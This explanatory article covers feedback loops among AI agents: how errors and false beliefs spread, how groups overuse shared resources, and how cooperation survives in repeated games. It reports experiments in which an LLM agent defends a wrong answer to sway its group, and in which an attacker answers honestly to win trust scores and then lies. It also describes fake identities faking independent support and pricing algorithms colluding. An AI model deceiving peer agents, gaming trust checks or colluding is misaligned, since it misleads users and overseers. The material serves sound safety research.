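# Feedback loops between AI agents: how they spread falsehood and exploitation, and when they sustain cooperation

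## What a feedback loop between agents is

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out. Most current agents run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. Other software turns some of the model's output into actions, such as sending a message, running code or placing an order. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the work of such an agent as a repeated cycle of planning, acting and observing the outcome. Much simpler programs can also be agents, such as a script that reads a rival's price every morning and resets the seller's own price.

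When several agents share a setting, one agent's action is often another's observation. A feedback loop exists when agent A's output changes what agents B and C do, and what they do changes A's later inputs or rewards. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a loop can amplify or dampen behaviour. A deviation grows with each pass through an amplifying loop and shrinks with each pass through a damping one. Suppose three agents are writing a market report and A misreads a figure. B quotes the figure, C cites both A and B for it, and when A checks its work, it finds two sources that agree. If C instead looks up the figure in the original document, the loop dampens the error, which is gone a round later.

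The deviation may be a false belief or a selfish act. Misinformation means false or misleading claims, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Extractive behaviour means gaining by taking more from a shared resource or from other parties than one contributes. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. This is slightly more convenient for the user, but everyone else finds the restaurants full.

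That example is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by defecting (acting selfishly) but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents, A and B, choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell below gives A's payoff and then B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
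| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 points by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A gets one more point by defecting in either case, and the same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 point each, when they would have gotten 2 each if both had cooperated.

The game has no feedback loop if the agents play it only once. If they play it repeatedly, B can use A's move in one round as evidence when choosing its own move in the next. Each can then answer cooperation with cooperation, which game theorists call direct reciprocity. When many agents share a common-pool resource, a stock that overuse depletes, one agent's overuse can also provoke the others to take more.

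Cooperation between two agents can harm others. If A and B are two petrol stations and "cooperate" means keeping the price high, the payoffs in the table stay the same, but drivers pay for the 2 that each station gets when both cooperate.

### Loop gain

At least early on, whether a deviation grows or dies out depends on a single number, the loop gain. If each wrong claim leads to g further wrong claims one round later, the loop gain is g. With 100 wrong claims at the start, the agents make 100 × gⁿ new ones in round n.

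| Round | New wrong claims, g = 1.2 | New wrong claims, g = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 120 | 80 |
| 2 | 144 | 64 |
| 3 | 173 | 51 |
| 4 | 207 | 41 |
| 5 | 249 | 33 |
| 6 | 299 | 26 |
| 7 | 358 | 21 |
| 8 | 430 | 17 |
| 9 | 516 | 13 |
| 10 | 619 | 11 |

By round ten, the columns differ by a factor of nearly 58. A gain below 1 still adds errors. The total over all rounds is 100 / (1 − g), so the original 100 errors grow to a total of 500 at g = 0.8 and 2,000 at g = 0.95.

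Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) measured this number directly in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*. They connected six copies of the language model grok-4.3, planted a false answer in one copy, and counted how many of its neighbours adopted it. Over 36 invented two-choice tasks, an average of 0.67 neighbours adopted the answer when each agent had two neighbours, 1.33 when each had four, and 1.67 when each had five. In every arrangement, one third of the agents that saw the false answer adopted it, so the gain was one third of the number of neighbours and passed 1 between two and four neighbours.

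The one third comes from the stated reliabilities of the sources. Each agent held a private source rated between 0.74 and 0.90, and the false report was rated 0.80. Only two of the six private sources were rated lower than the false report, and the model followed the stated numbers in all 420 decisions. The experiment is therefore a good check on the arithmetic of connections but, as Niu and colleagues acknowledge, it does not estimate how readily a model picks up an error in ordinary work. It also shows how spread can stop even when the gain starts above 1. On the 12 tasks that the researchers let run to the end, the false answer reached 20% of the other agents when each had two neighbours, and 33% when each had four or five. With five neighbours, a single step was enough to reach every agent that would accept the false answer, so it could spread no further.

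The gain depends on how many agents receive a claim, what share of them adopt it, and how long each adopter keeps repeating it. A designer can work on all three. In the model of Niu and colleagues, checking facts in advance leaves fewer agents open to the claim, rejecting it on arrival lowers the share that adopt it, and correcting it later shortens the time adopters spend repeating it. Adding connections raises the gain only if every connection carries as much traffic as before. If each sender divides a fixed total of communication among its recipients, and agents are equally easy to persuade, the gain stays the same however dense the network is.

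*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models how a false claim spreads through a network where every agent reads k others. The claim spreads at first if β × k exceeds δ, where β is the chance that one exposure leads an agent to adopt the claim and δ is the share of adopters that drop it each round. Xie and colleagues fitted this model to teams of language models in four different layouts and found δ between 0 and 0.025. Agents that had adopted the claim almost never dropped it, so even a modest rate of spread was enough for it to grow. The paper defines a false consensus as a state in which the share of agents holding a false claim stays above a set threshold for a set number of rounds.

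The same arithmetic applies to prices. *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), a post by the biologist Michael Eisen that the AI Incident Database reprints, describes two Amazon sellers who were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of an out-of-print textbook. Eisen tracked their prices day by day. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other seller's program then set its own at 1.270589 times that. Each daily round therefore multiplied the prices by about 1.268, the product of the two factors, and at that rate a $100 book passes $23 million in 52 days. Neither rule is absurd by itself. If both programs had used the factor 0.9983, the product would have been 0.9966 and the prices would have fallen slowly. The gain depended on both rules, so nobody could have found it by testing one program alone. The loop ended only when one seller's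 price dropped to $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed, and the other seller's program then set its price at $134.97.

### How agents affect each other

Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent affects another as a link. Messages are the most obvious kind. Shared records, such as documents, code and web pages, tend to last longer. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), honest agents may accept a fabricated claim, store it in memory and republish it in articles that other agents later find by searching. The belief can then persist after the fabricators have withdrawn. Votes combine many judgements into one count. An agent that sees the count before it votes may follow it and ignore its own evidence, and a run of such choices is an information cascade. Prices let sellers react to each other, as the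 textbook programs did. Reputations, such as ratings, affect who gets the next job or reader. A common resource links agents most indirectly, because each one may notice only that less is left.

Agents can therefore form a loop without exchanging messages, so message logs can miss it. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately connected agents across business functions, except in coding tools that assign subtasks to worker agents. But assistants working for different employees of one company could already encounter each other's work in shared documents, calendars and code.

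### Three speeds of reinforcement

Reinforcement, by which something that has already occurred or succeeded becomes more likely to recur, runs at three speeds.

A feedback loop within a conversation takes seconds or minutes. A language model bases each new passage on the text before it, so a claim that has already appeared can become more likely to appear again. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) covers 73 variants of a set-up in which language models interact in a closed loop. The models' vocabulary kept growing, but the meaning of what they wrote converged. This may happen because feeding output back as input strengthens whatever already dominates, though that explanation has not been established. The model itself doesn't change on this timescale, and clearing the conversation ends the loop unless an agent has saved the claim elsewhere.

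Training works more slowly and changes the model itself. Developers adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that rewarded actions become more frequent. If the reward depends on how other agents respond, their responses shape the model, and every copy carries the resulting habit from one conversation to the next. Hammond and colleagues think it plausible that training agents on their performance relative to others, where one agent's loss is another's gain, would favour traits such as aggression and deception. They argue by analogy with evolution, and the claim needs testing.

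The third route is people's choice of which agents to use. Users keep the agents that serve them well and drop the others, and developers copy the ones that sell. The population of agents can therefore change even if no single agent learns anything. The assistant that books every table in town may win customers by doing so, since the people it harms are not its users.

These routes can connect, because text that agents produce today may become training data for later models, although Hammond and colleagues cite early work suggesting that worries about this are overblown. The routes still need different remedies. Clearing a conversation does not remove a trained habit, and retraining one model does little if users then move to a rival that still has the habit.

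### A taxonomy of failures

Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, divide the failures of groups of agents into three kinds, based on what the agents want and what others want from them. Miscoordination is failure to cooperate despite a shared goal, as when two cars yield to an ambulance by pulling over to opposite sides. Conflict is failure to cooperate when goals differ but overlap. The term covers any outcome in that setting that could be better for one agent without being worse for another, including mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Collusion is cooperation that others do not want, typically secret and at a third party's expense. They also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. Three bear directly on feedback: network effects, where small changes in agents or their connections greatly alter the behaviour of the whole; selection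 pressures, which determine the traits that survive training and users' choices; and destabilising dynamics, where agents that adapt to one another produce runaway or unpredictable behaviour. The other four are unequal information, difficulties of commitment and trust, goals or abilities that emerge only in groups, and security weaknesses peculiar to groups.

In February 2025, *New Report*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of the taxonomy, said that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. That judgement is now dated, since by August 2026 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) described agents as rapidly becoming more powerful and common while incidents mounted.

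### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical models can show what follows from their assumptions, such as that errors multiply when g exceeds 1, but not whether those assumptions hold. Niu and colleagues also calculate how many independent opinions an agent needs for a reliable majority vote. They warn that real AI models may share errors from training, in which case ten opinions may be little more reliable than one.

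Experiments on language models can isolate a cause by changing one thing and holding the rest fixed. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite they tested whether the model could still answer ten factual questions about the original. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. This is solid evidence that facts can gradually be lost as text is passed along, but weaker evidence about agents now in use, because GPT-3.5 is several generations old and no reader in the chain sent a correction back.

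Studies of human groups can show how feedback loops develop among people who have something to lose. Applying their results to AI agents is risky because, as Reid and colleagues point out, many agents may be copies of one design. A single flaw can then appear in all of them at once, which doesn't happen in a workforce of employees who think independently.

Researchers who observe systems in use can study behavior with real stakes, but they cannot control the conditions. Hammond and colleagues report a 2020 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which adopting pricing algorithms was associated with a 28% rise in margins where two stations competed. They consider this strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to collude. It may well be, but we cannot tell from margins how a program set its prices, and stations that adopt such software may differ from those that do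 not.

Incident reports show that something can happen, but they are poor evidence of how often it does, because uneventful days produce no report. The cause may also remain in dispute. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while high-speed trading programs reacted to one another, and trading volume reached almost eight times that of the same time the day before. The crash became the standard example of a feedback loop between automated agents. Hammond and colleagues note that more recent studies concluded that the programs did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market.

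## Theory: how a group comes to share a false belief

A group can settle on a false belief even if every member is honest and most start with good evidence. Theorists have found several ways for this to happen, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

### Information cascades

In one model, agents in a line take turns choosing between two answers, X and Y. Only one is right, and beforehand both are equally likely. Each agent has a private signal, a piece of evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time, independently of the other agents' signals. Each agent also sees what the agents ahead of it chose, but not their signals. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) and independent work by the economist Abhijit Banerjee showed that agents in such a line soon start ignoring their own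 signals. In a simple version from *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), an agent that finds X and Y equally likely follows its own signal.

Agent A has only its own signal, so it follows that signal. B can work out A's signal from A's choice. If B's signal agrees with A's, B makes the same choice, and if it disagrees, the two cancel out and B follows its own. Either way, both choices reveal the signals behind them. If A and B chose differently, C has only its own signal to go on, as A did. But suppose both chose X and C's signal points to Y. The odds in favour of X are then (0.7/0.3) × (0.7/0.3) × (0.3/0.7), or 7 to 3, so C should choose X anyway. C would have chosen X whatever its signal was, so D learns nothing from C's choice and faces the same decision C did, as does every agent after D.

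The first two signals are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the other 42% of cases, the signals cancel out and the next two agents start afresh. The group therefore eventually settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.09/0.58, or about 15.5%.

| Agents so far | No cascade yet | Locked onto right answer | Locked onto wrong answer |
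|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.0% | 49.0% | 9.0% |
| 4 | 17.6% | 69.6% | 12.8% |
| 6 | 7.4% | 78.2% | 14.4% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 83.4% | 15.3% |
| No limit | 0% | 84.5% | 15.5% |

If 101 agents instead voted on their own signals without seeing each other's choices, the majority would be wrong about once in 77,000 votes. Adding agents to the line doesn't help, because on average only about three and a half of them act on their own evidence before a cascade starts. The thousandth agent has no more evidence to go on than the one that started the cascade. Five agents voting independently would be wrong 16.3% of the time, only slightly more often than a line of any length.

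The chance of a wrong cascade depends on what agents do when the evidence is tied. In the 1992 model they toss a coin, which makes their choices less informative and raises that chance to about 25%. The order of the signals also matters. If they arrive as X, X, Y, Y, everyone chooses X, but if the same four arrive as Y, Y, X, X, everyone chooses Y.

Cascades happen because agents see earlier agents' choices but not the evidence behind them. If agents also pass on their signals, later agents can use all of them, and the group converges on the truth. Letting agents report an exact probability instead of a yes or no can have the same effect, because even weak evidence then moves the report a little. A wide range of options isn't always enough, though. Wrong cascades still occur in Banerjee's model, where agents choose from a continuous range but only the exactly right choice earns anything.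 Cascades also require a limit on how strong an agent's evidence can be, since an agent with strong enough evidence would ignore the crowd.

A group can do worse when an expert chooses first. If A is even slightly more reliable than the others, B ignores its own signal at once and everyone copies A. Bikhchandani and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be better for the best-informed to choose last, when they can still break a cascade.

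A cascade is also fragile, because it rests on the evidence of a few early agents however many have joined since. A public signal slightly weaker than one agent's private evidence can be enough to break it. In the 1992 paper's example, signals are right 75% of the time, and the chance of ending up in the right cascade is 81% without public information. That chance rises to 86% if an average of one further signal per 1,000 agents becomes public, and to 98% with ten per 1,000. Even occasional independent checks therefore weaken the feedback loop if everyone sees the results. However, weak public information released before the first choice can leave some agents worse off, because it makes early choices less revealing.

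All of this assumes that agents weigh evidence perfectly and that their signals are independent. Economists have tested the first assumption on people in the laboratory. The second is doubtful for copies of one language model, which may share errors from training.

### Opinion averaging

Unlike agents in a cascade, who choose once, agents in a discussion revise their views many times. The standard model of this process comes from the statistician Morris DeGroot. Each agent's opinion is a number, such as the probability it gives to a claim being true. In every round, the agent replaces that number with a weighted average of the opinions it listens to, which may include its own. The update is p(t) = T·p(t−1), where p(t) lists everyone's opinions in round t and each row of the table T lists the weights one agent gives to each opinion.

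Opinions usually converge on a single number if every agent can reach every other through some chain of listeners. An exception is two agents that each copy only the other, which will swap opinions forever. When opinions do converge, the final number is a weighted average of the starting opinions, and an agent's influence is its weight in that average. Suppose A listens equally to B and C, B listens only to A, and C listens only to B. A and B then each have an influence of 2/5, and C has 1/5. C has less influence because only A listens to it, and A gives half its attention to B.

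Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, asked when a large group that learns this way converges on the truth. They assumed that each starting opinion equals the truth plus an independent error that averages zero. The group converges on the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential agent shrinks towards zero as the group grows. Otherwise, that agent's error still affects the group's final belief, however large the group becomes.

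If links run both ways and agents give equal weight to everyone they listen to, an agent's influence is proportional to its number of links. Suppose a hub is linked to 100 other agents, each linked only to the hub, and every agent counts its own opinion as one more link. The hub's influence is then 101/301, or about 34%, and each other agent's is 0.7%. The typical error of the final consensus is about a third of a single agent's error, whereas it would be about a tenth if all 101 agents listened to each other equally. Adding more agents around the hub barely reduces the error, because the hub's influence never falls below one third.

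A small group's errors can also stay in the consensus. This happens if the group stays small as the network grows and everyone gives it at least some minimum of attention, directly or through others. Golub and Jackson also point out that how fast a group agrees has nothing to do with whether it is right.

Two later papers show how much the result depends on its assumptions. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) considers groups in which only some agents start with an opinion. Each starting opinion spreads to the agents nearest to it, and its final weight depends on how well connected those agents are. A network that would find the truth if everyone had evidence may therefore use only a fraction of the evidence available. In *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018), the truth itself keeps changing and agents weigh their neighbours' estimates more cleverly. Even so,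 they learn well only if the distributions of their neighbours' signals differ enough. If all the signals have the same distribution, learning falls short in every network, which is discouraging for groups of identical agents with similar sources.

### One stubborn agent

Agents in DeGroot's model have no lasting attachment to their starting opinions. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen changed this in 1990. In their model, an agent's next opinion is

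γ × (its starting opinion) + (1 − γ) × [α × (its current opinion) + (1 − α) × (the weighted average of its neighbours' opinions)].

Here γ is the agent's attachment to its starting opinion and α is its resistance to its peers, both between 0 and 1. If γ is 0 for every agent, the model reduces to DeGroot's.

Suppose all the ordinary agents have γ = 0 and start with opinion 0, while one stubborn agent stays at 1 and contributes 10% of each ordinary agent's next opinion. The gap between the ordinary agents and the stubborn one shrinks by a tenth each round, so the ordinary agents are at 0.65 after ten rounds and pass 0.99 after 44. A smaller share would slow this down, but they would still converge to 1 because nothing pulls them back toward 0.

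If the ordinary agents are also somewhat attached to their starting opinions, they move only partway towards the stubborn agent's opinion. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for the stubborn agent's share of the group's final average opinion. In a group of six where the five others have γ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, that share is 85% if the stubborn agent is the hub of a star, 56% if all agents hear each other and give it a fifth of their attention, and 42% if it is at the edge of a star. Adding agents that divide their attention equally shrinks the share towards zero in the last two arrangements, but it never falls below 82% at the hub.

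In March 2026 Abedini and colleagues tested the model on groups of four to eight agents, using six language models. The agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds and reported in each round how likely they thought each option was. One agent had instructions to defend a wrong answer. The researchers fitted the equation to the reported opinions afterwards, although the agents themselves had not calculated any averages. It accounted for between 85% and 98% of the variation, depending on the model and the type of question. This fit is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers chose the parameters to match the data. In a better test, they fitted the parameters to the data up to round 7 and used them to predict rounds 8 to 10. The predictions accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation, although opinions have often settled by then, which makes them easier to predict.

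The predicted ranking of positions also held. In groups of six, the attacker talked 65% of the ordinary agents out of a right answer when it was the hub of a star, 33% when everyone heard everyone, and 24% when it was at the edge. These figures cover only questions that the group got right without an attacker. One stubborn, persuasive agent can therefore move the whole group, but how often it does depends heavily on its position. Many agent systems are built with a hub, an agent that hands out work to the others.

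Trust scores can limit an attacker's influence, but they need updating in case the attacker changes its behaviour. The researchers scored each agent on ten practice questions with known answers and told the others how far to trust it. With Qwen3-235B, this cut the attacker's success rate from 22% to 3%. But an attacker that answered the practice questions honestly and then began to lie succeeded 61% of the time, much more often than with no trust scores. When the researchers also updated the scores on a random fifth of the later questions, its success rate fell to 8%. With GPT-OSS-120B, the same kind of attacker succeeded 95% of the time against fixed scores and 15% against updated ones, compared with 9% for an attacker when there were no scores.

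### Thresholds and beliefs that outlast their cause

In averaging models, even slight exposure to a claim has a slight effect on an agent's belief. Many beliefs spread differently, because an agent ignores a claim until several of its neighbours hold it. This is called complex contagion. In simple contagion, one exposure is enough, and the models of Niu and colleagues and Xie and colleagues mostly work this way.

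The difference shows in a very large group where each agent looks at three randomly chosen others each round. Under a simple rule, an agent believes a claim if at least one of the three does. Under a complex rule, at least two must believe it. If x is the current share of believers, the next round's share is 1 − (1 − x)³ under the simple rule and 3x² − 2x³ under the complex one.

| Round | One of three, starting at 1% | Two of three, starting at 40% | Two of three, starting at 60% |
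|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 35.2% | 64.8% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 28.4% | 71.6% |
| 3 | 23.8% | 19.7% | 80.3% |
| 4 | 55.7% | 10.1% | 89.9% |
| 5 | 91.3% | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

Under the complex rule, a claim believed by 1% of the group falls to 0.03% after one round. The group has two stable states, one where nobody believes the claim and one where everybody does, with a tipping point at 50%. The loop gain is close to zero for a rare claim and rises as the claim spreads. If a planted false claim vanishes in a test, that is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if half the group already believed it.

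Because the group has two stable states, a false belief can persist after its original cause is gone, an effect called hysteresis. Suppose a fabricator directly persuades a fixed share of all agents in every round, while the rest follow the two-of-three rule. If that share is 10%, belief rises from zero and settles at one sixth of the group, and it dies out when the fabricator stops. If the share is 12%, belief reaches 25% after ten rounds and passes half only in round 26, but four rounds later it is at 92%. If the fabricator stops then, the belief stays, because almost every agent now sees mostly other believers. The critical share separating these two outcomes is exactly one ninth.

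To bring the group back to the truth, a corrector has to persuade more than a ninth of the agents in every round, the same threshold as for spreading the claim. If it persuades only 10%, five sixths of the group go on believing the claim. Stopping the source is therefore enough only if it happens early, but the share of believers hardly moves for many rounds before it jumps, so watching it gives little warning.

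These numbers depend on the group being large and well mixed. In a small group, chance alone can push belief past the tipping point, and if agents need different amounts of reinforcement, a few that are easy to persuade can set off the rest. The layout of the network also matters. If agents form a ring, each linked to the two nearest on either side, and each permanently adopts a claim once two of its neighbours have, then two adjacent believers will convert the whole ring. If the same number of links instead connects random agents in a large network, two believers will rarely share a neighbour, so the claim usually stops spreading. Simple contagion, by contrast, spreads faster over random links. Cutting long-distance links is therefore a sensible way to slow a claim that spreads on one exposure, but it does little against one that spreads by reinforcement within clusters. Measured adoption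 curves can show which kind of rule a language model follows.

A rule that requires several sources protects against a lone liar only if the sources are separate. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coordinated group can create many identities and repeat one claim through all of them, so that the claim seems to have independent support without any new evidence. Two accounts with one owner would satisfy the two-of-three rule. The paper proposes that agents record the evidence and source behind each change of belief, so that the system can reject weakly supported changes. In the example, such a record would help only if it showed that the two accounts have the same owner.

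### Correction that arrives late

A checker needs time to read a claim, look for evidence and reply, and the agents keep interacting in the meantime. Whether a late correction still works depends on how strong it is.

Let x(t) be the group's deviation from the truth in round t, positive if its estimate is too high and negative if it is too low. If a corrector removes a fraction c of the deviation each round, then x(t+1) = (1 − c)·x(t). The deviation shrinks toward zero for any c between 0 and 2. When c is between 1 and 2, each correction overshoots the truth, but by less each time.

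If the corrector reacts to the value from one round earlier, then x(t+1) = x(t) − c·x(t−1), and the deviation dies out only if c is below 1. Substituting x(t) = zᵗ gives z² − z + c = 0. When c is above ¼, this equation has two complex solutions of size √c, so the deviation swings back and forth, and the swings shrink only if √c is less than 1.

| Round | c = 1.2, on time | c = 0.5, one round late | c = 1, one round late | c = 1.2, one round late |
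|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.20 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −1.40 |
| 3 | −0.01 | −0.25 | −1.00 | −1.16 |
| 4 | 0.00 | −0.25 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.00 | −0.13 | 1.00 | 1.91 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.29 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 | −1.01 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.06 | −1.00 | −2.55 |

A correction of strength 1.2 nearly eliminates the error in two rounds if it arrives on time. If the same correction arrives one round late, it amplifies the error instead of damping it, because the corrector keeps pushing in the same direction after the error has changed sign.

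*Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) extends this calculation to networks of agents that also average their opinions. If only the corrector pulls the agents towards the truth, the limit on c for a delay of d rounds is 2·sin(π/(4d + 2)). The limit is 2 for no delay, 1 for one round, 0.618 for two and 0.285 for five. If messages between agents are as late as the corrections, the sum of the neighbours' pull and the corrector's pull has to stay below the limit.

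A slow checker therefore has to correct weakly, which leaves more error. Suppose faulty agents push the group's estimate up by 0.1 each round. A stable loop settles where the correction balances the push, at a deviation of 0.1/c. With c = 0.5, the deviation is 0.2. A checker that is five rounds late must keep c below 0.285 to keep the loop stable, so the deviation is at least 0.35.

Itkin also proposes a method for placing a limited number of correctors. It adds them one at a time, each time choosing the agent whose correction would most reduce an index of how easily the network drifts from the truth. The method is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the largest possible reduction in that index. In an example with three clusters of five agents joined by single links, eight correctors placed this way cut the index from 9.1 to 2.3. Random placement cut it to 2.5 on average, and choosing the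 agents with the most links cut it only to 2.9, so the best-connected agents are not always the best ones to correct. The guarantee applies only to the index, and in one of Itkin's examples the placement with the lower index leaves a larger average squared error.

The evidence from language models is mixed. In one experiment, agents estimated numbers and were prompted to follow a correction of strength 0.5 calculated by outside software. When the correction was five rounds late, the estimates swung to both sides of the truth in 58% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. When it was immediate, they did so in at most 4% of runs. Language models can therefore pass on a delayed correction and produce the predicted swings, but the experimenter had built the correction rule into the task.

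Ordinary fact-checking may not follow that rule. In September 2026 Itkin ran discussions of 400 factual questions in which three agents faced four others that always gave wrong answers. A checker responded either immediately or five rounds late. The agents declined to answer so often that Itkin could not tell whether the delay made their errors fluctuate more or less. An error rate cannot fall below zero, so it cannot overshoot the truth as an estimate can. However, Itkin shows with a small worked example that it can still oscillate if faulty agents keep pushing it up.

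## Theory: when self-interest ruins a shared resource and when it sustains cooperation

Agents can spread overuse of a shared resource by copying each other's successes, just as they can spread a falsehood by copying each other's beliefs. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes a game simple enough to work through by hand. Four agents share a stock of at most 16 units. In each round, a restrained agent takes an eighth of the stock and an over-user takes a quarter. The remaining stock, s, then grows to s + 2s(1 − s/16) or to 16, whichever is smaller.

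If all four agents are restrained, each takes 2 units from the full stock. The remaining 8 units grow back to 16, so this can continue forever. If one agent always takes double, it gets 4 units in the first round and the others get 2 each. That leaves 6 units, which grow back only to 13.5. The stock keeps shrinking until it settles near 7.1. By then the over-user gets about 1.8 units a round and the others 0.9, so even the over-user gets less than the 2 it would get if all four were restrained. With two persistent over-users, the stock collapses.

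The tipping point follows from the growth rule. If a share r of the agents is restrained, the group leaves r/2 of the stock behind. When the stock is low, s/16 is close to zero and the remainder roughly triples. A low stock can therefore recover only if 3 × r/2 is more than 1, so more than two thirds of the agents must be restrained. In a group of four, that means at least three.

The game lasts 20 rounds. If nobody changes behaviour, the agents take these totals:

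| Over-users | Each restrained agent | Each over-user | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | – | 160.0 |
| 1 | 23.1 | 46.1 | 115.4 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 12.5 | 37.4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 21.6 |
| 4 | – | 4.0 | 16.0 |

The first agent to overuse the stock gains about 6 units, because it takes large harvests before the stock runs down. It would take about 50 rounds for its total to fall below what it would have earned if every agent had shown restraint. A second agent that switches to overuse cuts its own total from 23.1 to 12.5. An agent that could work this out would stay restrained once another agent was overusing the stock.

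An agent that imitates the highest earner in its group learns to overuse the resource instead. Everyone draws on the same stock, so an over-user always gets exactly twice as much as a restrained agent, however little is left. The imitator copies the over-user, and its own income then falls by nearly half. It can't detect the damage by comparing its income with its neighbour's, because overuse lowers both in the same proportion.

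Comparisons between groups can favour restraint. Willis and colleagues model users who each compare their AI assistant's payoff with that of a random peer, possibly from another group. The user copies the peer's choice of model and instructions with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the peer's lead on a scale from 0 to 1. A user therefore copies an equally successful peer half the time, and a peer with the largest possible lead 73% of the time. An agent in a fully restrained group earns 40 units, compared with 12.5 for an over-user in a ruined group.

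That helps mainly when groups are small. In a group of 64 with a stock of 256, a single over-user lowers the stock only to about 252 and gets 3.9 units a round indefinitely. Over-users do better than they would if everyone showed restraint until nearly 24% of the group overuses the stock, and the stock collapses when a third of the group does. In the simulations of Willis and colleagues, selfish strategies did come to dominate groups of 64.

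### Replicator dynamics

The standard model of such imitation is replicator dynamics, in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. Take the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, and let x be the share of cooperators in a large population whose members meet at random. A cooperator earns 2x on average and a defector earns 1 + 2x. The share of cooperators changes at the rate x(1 − x) multiplied by their advantage, which is −1 here, so

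dx/dt = −x(1 − x).

If 90% of agents cooperate at the start, 50% still do at time 2.2 and only 10% at time 4.4. Over the same period, the average payoff, which is 1 plus the share of cooperators, falls from 1.9 to 1.1. Martin Nowak points out in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006) that selection steadily makes such a population worse off, because defectors always earn more than cooperators, but everyone earns less as defectors spread. Cooperation survives only if something changes who meets whom, what agents know about each other or the payoffs they receive.

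### Playing again

The simplest such change is for the same two agents to meet again. Suppose each plays grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other agent defects and then defects forever. After every round, there is a probability δ that another round follows. Defecting now earns T = 3 instead of R = 2, a one-off gain of T − R = 1. In every later round, both agents then get P = 1 instead of R = 2, a loss of R − P = 1. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so cooperating is at least as good if

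(R − P) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R, which is the same as δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 1/2.

At δ = 0.8, an agent can expect 10 points by cooperating throughout and 7 by defecting. At δ = 0.3, it can expect 2.9 by cooperating and 3.4 by defecting.

Cooperation requires that the agents not know which round is the last. If they know the game ends after round ten, neither has a reason to cooperate in round ten, because no later round is at stake. Both will then defect in round ten whatever happens in round nine, so they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first.

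Grim trigger also has no way to recover from a mistake. Tit-for-tat, which won two computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, is more forgiving. It cooperates first and then copies the other agent's last move. But if one of two tit-for-tat agents defects by accident, they take turns defecting and average 1.5 points a round instead of 2, until another accident breaks the pattern. Nowak describes two strategies that correct such errors. Generous tit-for-tat sometimes cooperates after a defection, in this game half the time, so two agents using it return to cooperation after two rounds on average, including the round with the accident. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that move scored well and otherwise switches. If one of two agents using it defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation.

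Win-stay, lose-shift is also weak against an agent that always defects, which gets 3 points and 1 point in alternate rounds. That averages 2, the same as it would get by cooperating, so this game is a borderline case. Tit-for-tat is vulnerable because, in a population that uses it without errors, agents that always cooperate do just as well and can become common by chance, after which defectors can invade.

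### Extortion and generosity

Repetition also lets an agent exploit its partner while keeping the partner cooperative. In 2012, the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player in a long repeated prisoner's dilemma can force a fixed relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. In the game used here, one such extortionate strategy cooperates 80% of the time after the partner cooperates and never after the partner defects. The extortioner's average payoff then exceeds 1 by twice as much as the partner's does.

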